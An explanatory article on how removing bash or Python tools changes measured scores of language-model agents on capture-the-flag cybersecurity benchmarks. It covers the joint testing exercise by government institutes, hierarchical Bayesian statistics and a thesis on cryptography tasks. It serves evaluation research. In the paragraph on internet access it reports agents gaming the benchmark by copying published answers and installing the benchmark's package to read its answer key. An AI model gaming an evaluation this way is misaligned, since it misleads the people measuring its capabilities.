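# How removing tools such as bash or Python affects the measured capability of language model agents

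## What are an agent's tools, and what does it mean to remove one?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it submits an answer or stops. Its tools are the actions it can call by name. Two of the most common are bash, the standard command line of Linux systems, and Python, a programming language. Companies, universities and government institutes run agents to measure what a model can do, particularly in cybersecurity, and they sometimes remove a tool to find out how much a score depends on it. Researchers call this an ablation, an experiment in which they change one part of a system, hold the rest fixed, and measure the difference.

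"Without Python" can describe quite different experiments, and taking the label literally can lead readers to misread a result. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by government AI institutes in which the agents could no longer call a Python tool, although Python itself remained on the machine they were using.

### The agent loop

Suppose the task is to decode a short message in a file called note.txt. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the file itself. The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. It first sends the model the task and a description of each tool, including the tool's name and the form a call must take. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) includes one such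 prompt. To run Python, the model must output a single structured object containing the tool's name, `execute_python`, and the code to run, with no other text.

In the example, the model responds with a call to the bash tool and the command `cat note.txt`, which prints the file. The scaffold recognises the call and runs the command in the environment, which is the machine or container the agent acts in, with its files, installed programs and network access. The scaffold then adds the output, `aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=`, to the model's input and runs the model again. The output looks like Base64, a common way of writing data as ordinary characters, so the model's next call is `base64 -d note.txt`, which prints "hello world". The model submits those words, and a checking program compares them with the correct answer.

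Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the same cycle as three operations, repeated at each time step t:

```
Act:      r_t, a_t = Act(m_t)
Execute:  s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t-1}, a_t)
Update:   m_{t+1}  = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t)
```

Here m is the agent's memory, meaning the text the model receives; r is the model's response; a is the action within that response; s is the state of the environment; and o is the observation the environment returns. Designers also decide what the memory includes. For example, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built kept the opening prompt and only the last three responses and observations.

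Python would have done the decoding job just as well, with a script of two or three lines that reads note.txt, decodes it with a module from Python's standard library and prints the result. Both tools can run programs, read and write files, and process data, and each can launch the other. Bash is more convenient for chaining together existing programs, while Python suits longer calculations, such as the arithmetic on very large numbers that cryptography tasks often need. But an agent with only one of the two can usually do what the other does, as long as the necessary software is present.

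### What "removing Python" can mean

The three operations show where a removal takes effect. Deleting the callable tool changes Execute, because the scaffold no longer accepts that action. Deleting the tool's description changes m, the text the model works from. Uninstalling Python changes s, the environment. Cutting off the internet also changes s, but it leaves every program already on the machine untouched.

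| What the evaluator removes | What the agent loses | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| The callable Python tool | The direct way to run Python | The Python software, within reach of bash; any mention of the tool in the prompt |
| The tool's description | The information that the tool exists and how to call it | The callable tool itself; the Python software |
| The Python software | Python by any route, and other programs that depend on it | Bash and programs in other languages; the named tool, if nobody deletes it, but its calls fail |
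| Package installation and the internet | Missing libraries, documentation, published solutions | All tools, their descriptions and everything already installed |

A test can combine several of these changes, which affects what it measures. The institutes' test removed the callable Python tool but left the software installed, and the prompt still listed the missing tool as available. The test therefore measured dependence on one particular way of running Python, mixed with the effect of a false instruction. It provides little evidence of how the agents would manage on a machine without Python, and Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling it as a more disruptive future test.

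*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) removes callable tools more cleanly. It tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 5, and uses a Claude Code option that disallows chosen tools. One condition removed the file-editing tools, so the model could change files only through the shell, and a separate condition removed the shell. The agent passed between 34 and 37 of 45 coding tasks in every condition, compared with 35 or 36 in three unmodified control runs. With only 45 tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 34 runs from 61% to 86%, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

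Uninstalling Python has its own confound, meaning something that changes along with the tool and could itself explain the difference in score. Many security programs are written in Python and stop working without it, so a lower score might reflect the loss of those programs more than the agent's inability to run its own scripts. If the agent can still install packages, it may also reinstall Python.

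Internet access raises a different problem, because it can supply answers as well as software. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to an existing security agent, along with a prompt that enabled it, and the share of tasks solved rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Part of the rise came from cheating, of which Lee and colleagues found 71 cases in the logs. In 63 the agent copied the answer from an outside source, and in eight it followed a published solution. In one run the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained the answers, and read the one it needed. The models in that study are now old, but the same problem applies to any public benchmark. If a score falls after an evaluator cuts the connection, the drop may only reflect lost access to published answers.

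### Capture-the-flag tasks and three benchmarks

Most of the security experiments use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver has to find a hidden string, the flag, usually by discovering and exploiting a weakness in a program, website or cipher. The usual categories are cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation of program flaws, and miscellaneous. Evaluators like CTFs because they are easy to score by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag.

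A match shows that the agent had the flag, but not how it got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step records of 1,435 attempts by six models and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. In the other cases, the flag might be exposed in the environment, or the model might recall it from training or reason its way to it without carrying out an attack. Some of this is harmless, since a beginner's task may need only one decoding step. But a model that remembers the answer doesn't need a tool to find it, so in tool-removal experiments, memorised tasks will tend to make any tool look less important than it is.

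Three benchmarks recur in the experiments, at three levels of difficulty.

**InterCode CTF**, the beginners' set, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition aimed at high-school students. According to *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), the agent gets one function that runs bash commands and another that submits flags. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excludes nine of the tasks, seven because they rely on competition servers that have shut down and two because they involve images, which a text-only model cannot read. The institutes' version has 79 tasks.

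**NYU CTF Bench** contains university-level challenges. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) started from 568 challenges in CSAW, New York University's annual competition, and checked by hand that 200 of them, from 2017 to 2023, could still be set up and solved. Lee and colleagues, however, counted 210 tasks in the benchmark and kept 180, after setting aside four they had used in development and dropping others they could not repair.

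**Cybench** is the professional-level set, with 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues graded difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The institutes ran all 40 tasks, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a version with 39, and Anthropic uses 35. *CT0* (2026) splits the 40 tasks into 171 smaller questions because the strongest models, given three attempts at each task, already solve more than 80% of the 33 whole tasks its developers had been using.

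Scores on Cybench have risen so fast that older results no longer describe current agents. In 2024 the best agents could solve only tasks that human teams had finished within 11 minutes. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports a top score of 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks in Anthropic's version of the benchmark in each of ten attempts, and judged the benchmark no longer informative enough about the strongest models. Removing a tool can still lower a perfect score, but the benchmark cannot show whether an extra tool would help an agent that already solves every task.

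Some low scores from 2026 also need careful reading, because they measure a model's safeguards and almost nothing about its skill. Kassianik and colleagues tested models with only bash, Python and a submission tool. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench, while Claude Fable 5 scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before calling any tool, and Sol refused 106.

The scaffold seems to matter too. Milner and colleagues tested six strong models, including GPT-5.5, and the median model recovered only 36% of Cybench flags. A tight budget does not explain the low score, since they allowed $3 per attempt and Kassianik and colleagues allowed at most $2.10. Part of the gap arises because the median is lower than the best model's score. Another part may come from the scaffold, which divided the work between a planner and several subordinate agents. Comparing a score with a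 tool from one study to a score without it from another is not an ablation.

On InterCode CTF, where GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in 2023, the same six models had a median of 79%. Some of the remaining fifth may be broken tasks rather than hard ones. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, from April 2026, is the broadest comparison on NYU CTF Bench. It tested ten models on all 200 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest with 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. Newer models very probably do better. On CTFTiny, a 50-task set from researchers at the same university, Milner and colleagues found a median of 86%.

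### Two ways to count success

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. They can summarise the results in two ways. For N tasks with k attempts at each, let c_i be the number of successes on task i.

- **Success rate** is the average of c_i / k over all N tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this measure, with five attempts at each of 70 tasks.
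- **Solved at least once** is the share of tasks for which c_i is 1 or more. It is closely related to pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, agents A and B might each attempt four tasks five times. Agent A solves two of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other two, so its success rate is 50% (10 of 20 attempts) and it solves 50% of the tasks at least once. Agent B solves each task on two of its five attempts, so its success rate is only 40% (8 of 20), but it solves 100% of the tasks at least once.

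The measures differ widely in practice. In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. It succeeded in 62.2% of all attempts, solved 78.7% of the tasks at least once, and solved 43.8% all five times. Seah and colleagues found that one of their two agents succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks. Success rate and the number of tasks solved every time can also rank models differently. On a set of short coding problems in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower success rate than GPT-5.4 but solved more of the problems on all five attempts.

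The choice of measure also affects how important a tool appears. Suppose an agent solves each task in a set with probability 0.4 when it has Python and 0.2 when it doesn't, so removing Python halves its success rate. If the agent instead gets ten independent attempts per task, the expected share of tasks solved at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the probability of success on each attempt. That share falls only from 99% to 89%. On very hard tasks, repeated attempts don't shrink the relative drop nearly as much. When p drops from 0.02 to 0.01, the share solved at least once falls from 18% to under 10%, so both measures roughly halve.

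## What happened when bash or Python was taken away from two agents?

The public experiment that comes closest to answering this question directly is the third joint testing exercise run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI systems. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led one on cybersecurity. Only the cybersecurity strand took tools away. The UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the agents, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

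*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network's main aim as improving methods for testing agents, ahead of ranking models. The page first appeared on 17 July 2025, so the runs are probably at least six months older than the full report of January 2026.

### How the institutes set up the test

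The institutes tested two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F and do not identify. Each model attempted each of the 79 InterCode tasks and 40 Cybench tasks ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. For Cybench, the institutes used an implementation and agents from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

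In this baseline condition the agents had two tools for running shell commands (`bash` and `bash_session`), a Python tool, a text editor, and a `give_up` tool for ending an attempt. The institutes then changed the temperature, the token limit, the prompt or the tools, one at a time. In one of the two tool conditions they removed both shell tools, which Seah and colleagues call removing bash, and in the other they removed the Python tool. A full run of one condition has 1,190 attempts per model, 790 on InterCode and 400 on Cybench.

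The installed software and the uncorrected prompt probably bias the result in opposite directions. The agents could still reach bash and Python, so the test understates how much they depend on either language. But the uncorrected prompt may have led them to waste steps on calls that could not work, so the test may overstate the effect of losing the tool itself. These runs don't show which bias is larger. To separate the two, the institutes would have needed another condition with the tool removed and the prompt corrected.

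Each institute varied different settings, so the tool-removal runs and the runs they are compared with may come from different computers and networks, which is another possible confound. The institutes ran baseline evaluations to check that their set-ups were consistent. This reduces the concern but doesn't quite remove it, because many InterCode failures involved internet access or missing programs, which can differ between installations.

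### What the agents did without a tool

Both agents struggled on Cybench even when they had every tool. The clearest baseline figures come from Seah and colleagues' prompt comparisons, run at a temperature of 1.0. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of InterCode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. Model F succeeded in 56.5% of attempts on InterCode and 8.2% on Cybench. The agents got file paths wrong, tried to run Python scripts directly in bash, and called tools by the wrong names.

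Success rates fell further when either bash or Python was removed. Model E's success rate fell most without bash. For Model F, Seah and colleagues report "minimal differences between tool removals", which could mean that its success rate fell little in both conditions or fell by about the same amount in each. Since they describe the overall decline as slight, Model F's success rate probably changed little whichever tool was removed.

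When either bash or Python was removed, both agents made more calls to the other tool. In many cases they used that tool to run the missing interpreter. They still occasionally called the removed tool, which Seah and colleagues attributed to the prompt.

Without bash, Model E also called the text editor about seven times as often as before, and Model F about twice as often. The agents may have been using bash to read and write files, with Model E relying on it more heavily for this. These ratios don't show how many calls each agent added, because a sevenfold rise from a very low starting point can mean fewer additional calls than a doubling from a high one.

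Model E's tendency to repeat itself may explain why losing bash hurt it more than Model F. In the baseline runs, Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of attempts, compared with 12.4% for Model F. It wrote nearly identical consecutive reasoning steps in 55.3% of attempts, compared with 3.6% for Model F. An agent that tends to repeat itself after a failure will be hurt more by an instruction that sends it to a missing tool.

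In 33% of its attempts, Model F called a tool that had never existed, most often one it named "unknown", while Model E did so in 2%. Model F also gave up much more readily, doing so in about 40% of its failed baseline attempts. The performance of an agent that already makes many invalid calls and abandons many tasks may drop less when one more call stops working.

This account is still a guess, because the institutes examined transcripts mainly from the baseline runs. For the tool-removal runs, they published counts of tool calls but no breakdown of why attempts failed. They also found that long Python output was cut off in 7.4% of cases for Model E and 1.7% for Model F, while the rate for bash was about 3% for both. If Model E had to rely more on Python once bash was gone, it would have lost the end of its output more often, which could explain part of its decline without any repetition.

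### Did token use really rise 120 times?

Seah and colleagues report that both agents used far more tokens after losing either tool. On InterCode without the Python tool, for example, they report that token use rose by 604 million (13 times) for Model E and by 372 million (120 times) for Model F. If correct, these would be the most dramatic results in the experiment, but they do not fit the other token figures from the same test.

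For Model F, a rise of 372 million tokens that is also a 120-fold rise implies a baseline of about 3.1 million tokens for all 790 InterCode attempts, or roughly 4,000 per attempt. But two attempts that reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens would use 5 million, more than that whole baseline, and Model F reached the limit on InterCode about 4% of the time. It isn't clear whether that means 4% of all attempts or 4% of failed ones. The table below assumes failed attempts, which conflicts less with the reported multiples, and uses the failure rates from the runs at temperature 1.0.

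| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rise without the Python tool | 604 million tokens (13 times) | 372 million tokens (120 times) |
| Baseline total this implies | 46 to 50 million | about 3.1 million |
| Baseline per attempt this implies | 59,000 to 64,000 | about 4,000 |
| Failed attempts that hit the limit | about 56 (22%) | about 14 (4%) |
| Tokens those attempts alone would use | about 140 million | about 34 million |

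Model F's attempts that hit the limit would alone use about eleven times its implied total. Model E's multiple has the same problem, since its attempts that hit the limit would use about three times its implied total. Both gaps are wider if the percentages refer to all attempts.

The success curves are also hard to reconcile with an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. The institutes calculated how often each agent would have succeeded under smaller token budgets. On InterCode, Model F's success rate passed 50% at a budget of 125,000 tokens, and both models' gains slowed markedly only after about 150,000. If attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, no more than about 3% of them could have used over 125,000, so Model F's curve should have flattened much earlier.

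One possible innocent explanation is that the baseline count covered only some of the attempts. Another is that one count left out text that the model re-reads at each step while the other included it. The published figures are not enough to tell, so neither multiple is safe to repeat as a measurement. The direction of the change is more believable, because Seah and colleagues report higher token use without either tool, and an agent that makes failed calls and then looks for another route will naturally process more text.

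The higher token use still matters, because the success rate may not reflect it. An agent that needs a longer search to solve the same tasks without its tool has become less efficient, even if its score stays the same. With a tighter token limit, it would presumably fail some of those tasks.

### How HiBayES estimates the effect of a tool

The institutes used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK AISI, to analyse the runs from all their variations together and judge which changes mattered. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed HiBayES for nested results, with repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within benchmarks.

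The layers matter because ten attempts at one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If an agent solves a task ten times out of ten, the last nine successes add little to what the first showed about its general ability. Treating all 790 InterCode attempts as independent therefore makes the error bars too narrow. Pooling attempts also gives larger benchmarks more weight. At temperature 1.0, Model E succeeded on about 48% of all attempts, but the simple average of its two benchmark scores was 39%. The pooled rate is higher only because InterCode has about twice as many tasks as Cybench.

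Seah and colleagues describe their chosen statistical model in words. It is a hierarchical beta-binomial regression, and in the notation that Luettgau and colleagues use for a similar case it looks roughly like this:

```
successes  ~ Binomial(10, θ)
θ          ~ Beta(φ·p, φ·(1 − p))
logit(p)   = task + model + token number + tools + prompt
             + temperature + (model × temperature)
task       ~ Normal(benchmark average, spread)
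```

The top line models the ten attempts at a task as independent, each succeeding with probability θ. The next line lets θ differ from the probability p that the regression predicts. When φ is large, θ stays close to p, but when φ is small, θ can be almost anything, and most tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

If p is 0.5 and φ = 20, most tasks have a success probability fairly near one half. With φ = 1, about 41% of tasks have a success probability below 10% or above 90%, and ten attempts at one task give about as much information about p as 1.8 independent attempts. The beta part of the "beta-binomial" accounts for this, so that repeated attempts don't make the analysis overconfident.

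Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general-purpose agents, and found that the models mostly passed or failed a given task on every attempt. The beta-binomial distribution fitted those results better than a plain binomial one, which is why it is worth the extra trouble. The InterCode results were less extreme, since each agent had mixed results on about half of the tasks (39 of 79 for Model E) and passed or failed every attempt at the rest.

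The third line contains the tool's effect. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. On that scale, removing a tool shifts every task by the same amount, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting success rate. A shift of −0.75 would lower a success rate of 10.5% to about 5% and a success rate of 67.5% to about 50%, so a loss of five points on Cybench and a loss of 18 points on InterCode can be the same effect in the model.

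The last line groups tasks by benchmark. If an agent fails one InterCode task ten times, the analysis moves the estimate for that task part of the way towards the InterCode average instead of treating the task as impossible. The fewer the attempts, the further the estimate moves. This is called partial pooling. The institutes also applied it to the two models, although two models give very little information about how much models differ in general. Adding a layer for the domain above the benchmark made the fit slightly worse.

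HiBayES is Bayesian, so the analyst must specify the plausible sizes of an effect before fitting the model. For the main effects, including the effect of tools, the institutes used a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a task that an agent solves half the time, this assumes a 95% chance that the effect leaves the success rate between 12% and 88%. For interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another, they used a standard deviation of 0.5, which narrows the range to between 27% and 73%. They say the narrower distribution helped the fitting procedure converge.

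These starting beliefs, or priors, shrink estimates towards zero, and they do so more when there is less data. If an effect estimated from the runs alone has a standard error of 0.3, the wider prior shrinks it by about 8% and the tighter one by about 26%. The choice of prior should therefore have changed the main tool effects little. It would have mattered more for an interaction between model and tool, but the analysis didn't include one.

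The software then combines the priors with the results to produce a range of likely values for each effect. If the statistical model is right, an effect has a 95% probability of lying within its 95% credible interval. Seah and colleagues do not define "significant", but they presumably mean that this interval excludes zero.

This method was a sensible choice. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compared it with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty and found that it gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. For example, its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The paper's code is part of the HiBayES package, so the comparison is not really an independent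 check, but the paper's main point, that an analysis should account for the layers in the data, is standard in other sciences.

In the analysis, removing a single tool had no significant effect on performance, and neither did changing the prompt. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, with Cybench far harder than InterCode. Model E tended to do better than Model F. Higher temperatures clearly hurt Model E's performance but had no clear effect on Model F's.

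The detailed results consistently show that Model E's performance declined with temperature, with its average InterCode score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The summary of best practices swaps the models and attributes this decline to Model F, so the detailed analysis is the better source for the temperature result.

### Why "no significant effect" doesn't mean "no effect"

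An experiment can find no significant effect because a tool makes no difference or because the experiment could not measure the difference well enough. For example, suppose the effect of removing bash has a credible interval from −0.65 to +0.05 on the logit scale. The effect is not significant because the interval includes zero, but for an agent that starts at 67.5%, the interval ranges from a fall to 52% to a rise to 69%. An evaluator who reported that bash makes no difference would be ignoring a possible loss of 15 percentage points.

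Seah and colleagues list limited statistical power among the test's weaknesses and write that the intervals "remain wide", especially after they divide the results by temperature, tools or prompt. They also tested only two variations of the tools and two of the prompt, because the models took so long to finish both benchmarks.

The credible intervals for Model E and Model F overlapped slightly, even though Model E scored about 11 percentage points higher on InterCode and slightly higher on Cybench. The analysis may measure the effect of tools more precisely than differences between models, since it can compare the same model on the same tasks with and without a tool. But if an 11-point gap between models was near the limit of what it could detect, it could easily have missed a tool effect of three or four points.

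Cybench provided little evidence about the effect of removing tools because both agents failed most attempts. Model E succeeded in 42 of 400 attempts (10.5%), and Model F in about 33 (8.2%). If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten with every tool available, removing one can't lower its score on that task. Any conclusion therefore rests largely on the InterCode tasks that an agent solved at least some of the time.

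The scores were near the floor more because of the models than because of the benchmark. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, DeepSeek V3.1, another open model, scored 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Open models have improved a great deal since then. In later tests by UK AISI, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 cybersecurity tasks as the best models released four months before it, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Repeating the tool removal with a model that strong would be a much better test, because it would solve far more Cybench tasks with its tools, leaving more room for a drop.

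The form of the regression is a more serious weakness. The chosen regression lets the effect of temperature differ between Model E and Model F, but Seah and colleagues report no such term for tools, so it estimates a single effect of removing bash for both models. Model E lost more without bash than Model F did, which suggests that the effect differs between them. If so, the estimate averages a real loss for Model E with an effect close to zero for Model F.

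Suppose that removing bash shifts Model E by −0.6 on the logit scale and leaves Model F unchanged. Model E's score on InterCode then falls from 67.5% to about 53%. A regression with one shared effect would estimate the shift at about −0.3 and predict a fall of about seven points for each model, which is only half of Model E's fall and is wrong for Model F because its score didn't change.

Averaging can also change whether an effect is significant. If the interval for each model alone extends 0.5 either side of the estimate, Model E's runs from −1.1 to −0.1, so its loss is significant. Pooling the two models narrows the interval to about 0.35 either side but moves the estimate to −0.3. The pooled interval runs from −0.65 to +0.05, which includes zero, so the shared effect is not significant.

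The framework can model interactions of this kind. In their GAIA example, Luettgau and colleagues let the benefit of extra reasoning vary by model and task difficulty, which showed a difference that a single shared effect would have hidden. They found that extra reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini on tasks of every difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones.

The institutes compared many versions of their regression, with different interactions, and kept the one that fitted best. They may have tried an interaction between model and tool and found that it didn't improve the fit. That would be only weak evidence against a difference between the models, because with two models and two removals, a term for a modest effect on one model adds little to the overall fit even when the effect is real. Publishing a separate estimate for each model and each missing tool would solve this, whichever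 version of the regression fits best.

The institutes' chart compares each setting with average performance, but readers need a comparison with the full set of tools to see the effect of losing bash. Suppose that, compared with the full set, removing bash lowers performance by 0.6 and removing Python lowers it by 0.3. If the average covers all three settings equally, it is 0.3 below performance with the full set. The chart would then show the setting without bash only 0.3 below average, half the actual drop, and the setting without Python exactly at average, as if removing Python had no effect.

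More attempts on the same tasks would not have helped much either. The institutes found that the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts per task but changed little between five and ten, as one would expect if most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. One benchmark had 79 tasks and the other had 40, most of them unsolved, so a few tasks that happen to need a shell can change the result.

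UK AISI's short introduction *HiBayES* promotes the method as a way to get reliable results from smaller datasets. The method uses the available data more efficiently, but an evaluator cannot use pooling to learn how a tool affects kinds of tasks that the benchmark barely contains, or tasks that the agent never solves.

Luettgau and colleagues offer a rule for judging whether removing a tool makes a difference. If the intervals for the two conditions don't overlap, the conditions differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the conditions are equivalent.

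The rule for equivalence is too lenient. For example, an agent with all its tools might have an interval from 45% to 55%, while a handful of attempts without Python gives an interval from 20% to 80%. Under the rule, the conditions count as equivalent because the narrower interval lies inside the wider one, even though the agent might have lost 30 percentage points. Collecting less data also makes the rule easier to satisfy. It would be sounder to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say three percentage points, and to claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin.

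*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for scoring language models, also recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. This rule is too strict. For two independent estimates of equal precision, it requires a gap of about 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test of the difference requires about 2.8. Because the overlap rule can miss real effects, evaluators should calculate an interval for the difference itself, pairing the results by task.

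For experiments like this one, *Don't Pass@k* makes the more useful suggestion of choosing the width of the intervals first and sampling until they reach it. The joint test fixed the number of attempts instead. Because extra attempts quickly stopped helping, an evaluator who followed this advice for tool removal would often have to add tasks as well.

### Putting the findings together

Seah and colleagues draw conclusions about tools in several places, and read quickly they seem to contradict one another.

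| Conclusion | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance "declined slightly" without a tool | The success rates observed in these runs | How much of the decline is chance, and how much comes from the false prompt |
| Removing a single tool had no significant effect | The HiBayES analysis of both models together | A modest effect on both models, or a larger one on Model E alone |
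| Access to more tools "appears to improve its performance" | The same decline, read in the opposite direction | Whether a tool beyond the baseline set would help |

Scores fell in the institutes' runs, but the analysis found no significant effect, so it could not establish that they would fall again on similar tasks. The description "slight" also covers Model E's loss without bash, which was the sharpest in the experiment and deserves separate mention.

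The evidence does not establish that more tools help. The institutes removed tools from a standard set but never added any, so the runs can't show what happens when the set grows. The agents with the full set also had accurate instructions, while the agents missing a tool had instructions that were wrong. Part of the apparent benefit of having both tools may therefore come from having a prompt that matches them.

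The institutes' practical advice is more cautious. They recommend ensuring that agents have what they need to complete every task, and warn that changes larger than the loss of one tool might matter more. They also propose testing an agent's bash and Python skills separately. That would help to explain Model E's result, because it is unclear from the present data whether the agent needs a shell or writes poor Python.

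## What happens when an agent cannot run code at all?

The agents in the institutes' test always had another way to run code, since bash could start Python and Python could start a shell. *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared agents that could only read and think, with no way to run code, to agents that could run Python. The experiment is small, but the thesis gives enough figures to reconstruct most of the counts behind its percentages.

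### The Delft experiment

The 15 tasks come from a benchmark that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AICrypto*, built with cryptography experts. A typical task supplies the source code of a flawed encryption program and its output, and the solver has to recover the original message. Iordache gave the agents three levels of access:

- **Reasoning only:** the agent could read the task's files but not run any code.
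- **Standard library:** the agent could also run Python, using only the modules that come with it.
- **Open environment:** the agent could also install any package or command-line program and use the internet.

Three models attempted each task three times at each level, for a total of 405 runs. The models were Claude 4.5 Haiku, which is small and fast, and two versions of Grok 4.1, one built for speed and one that reasons at length before answering. Each run could last at most 300 seconds and 25 steps.

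The table shows successful attempts by type of task, worked out from the reported percentages.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Reasoning only | Standard library | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 7 | 0 of 63 | 36 of 63 | 34 of 63 |
| Lattice problems | 2 | 2 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Home-made cipher | 1 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Classic ciphers | 2 | 5 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
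| Stream ciphers and hashes | 3 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| All | 15 | 7 of 135 (5.2%) | 58 of 135 (43.0%) | 53 of 135 (39.3%) |

Being able to run Python raised the success rate by 37.8 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 29 to 47 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts covered only 15 tasks. But at least seven tasks went from no successes to one or more, so running code almost certainly helped.

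Iordache mostly chose tasks where tools were likely to help, such as those that need modular arithmetic, so a random sample of cryptography tasks might well show a smaller gain.

### Why the two measures disagree

The agents had a higher success rate with the standard library, but they solved more tasks at least once in the open environment. Each of the three models attempted each task three times in each setting. Together, the models solved two of the 15 tasks (13%) at least once by reasoning alone, nine (60%) with the standard library and ten (67%) in the open environment.

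The tenth task was a classic cipher called Valentines Day, which one agent solved in one of the nine attempts. That success added 0.7 percentage points to the open environment's success rate but 6.7 points to its share of tasks solved. On the nine tasks that agents solved at both levels, they had six fewer successes in the open environment. This lowered its success rate but not the number of tasks solved, because agents still solved each task at least once.

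Iordache describes the open environment as the only level at which agents can solve Valentines Day. One success is weak evidence for that. If agents with the standard library also had a one-in-nine chance on each attempt, they would fail all nine attempts about 35% of the time.

The overall drop of 3.7 points combines a large gain on one task with a larger loss across the other 14. On BabyRSA 2019, successes rose from one in nine to eight in nine once agents could install SymPy, a mathematics package with a function for finding the next prime number. Python's standard library has no such function, so an agent without SymPy has to write its own. On the other 14 tasks combined, successes fell from 57 to 45 out of 126.

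The thesis also rates each level's stability by the standard deviation of its successes and failures, and by this measure the reasoning-only level is the most consistent. This gives no information beyond the success rate, since an agent that nearly always fails has a low standard deviation.

### Why RSA tasks need code that runs

RSA is an encryption system that uses arithmetic on very large whole numbers. The public key includes a number n, the product of two secret primes. To decrypt a message, the holder of the private key raises the encrypted number c to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, written c^d mod n.

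Wang and colleagues give a small example with n = 187 and c = 44. The secret power is 23, and the usual method is to square repeatedly and then multiply the needed powers together:

```
44^2  mod 187 = 66
44^4  mod 187 = 55
44^8  mod 187 = 33
44^16 mod 187 = 154

44^23 = 44^16 × 44^4 × 44^2 × 44, which leaves 22
```

GPT-4.1 got the first line wrong, writing 65 instead of 66. If every later step is correct, that error changes the final answer from 22 to 66. The decrypted message then looks nothing like the right one, so the answer doesn't show that the model was off by only one.

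Real tasks use much larger numbers. In one AICrypto task, n has about 300 digits. Decrypting with a private key of similar length takes roughly 1,500 multiplications, each of which requires about 90,000 single-digit products by hand. That is well over 100 million steps, not counting the divisions. Python does the whole calculation with one built-in function in a fraction of a second.

Language models make mistakes even when adding two numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without code, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most errors came from misaligning digits or from carrying. The carrying errors happened when a column added up to 9 or 10 and the model wrongly carried a one or failed to carry it.

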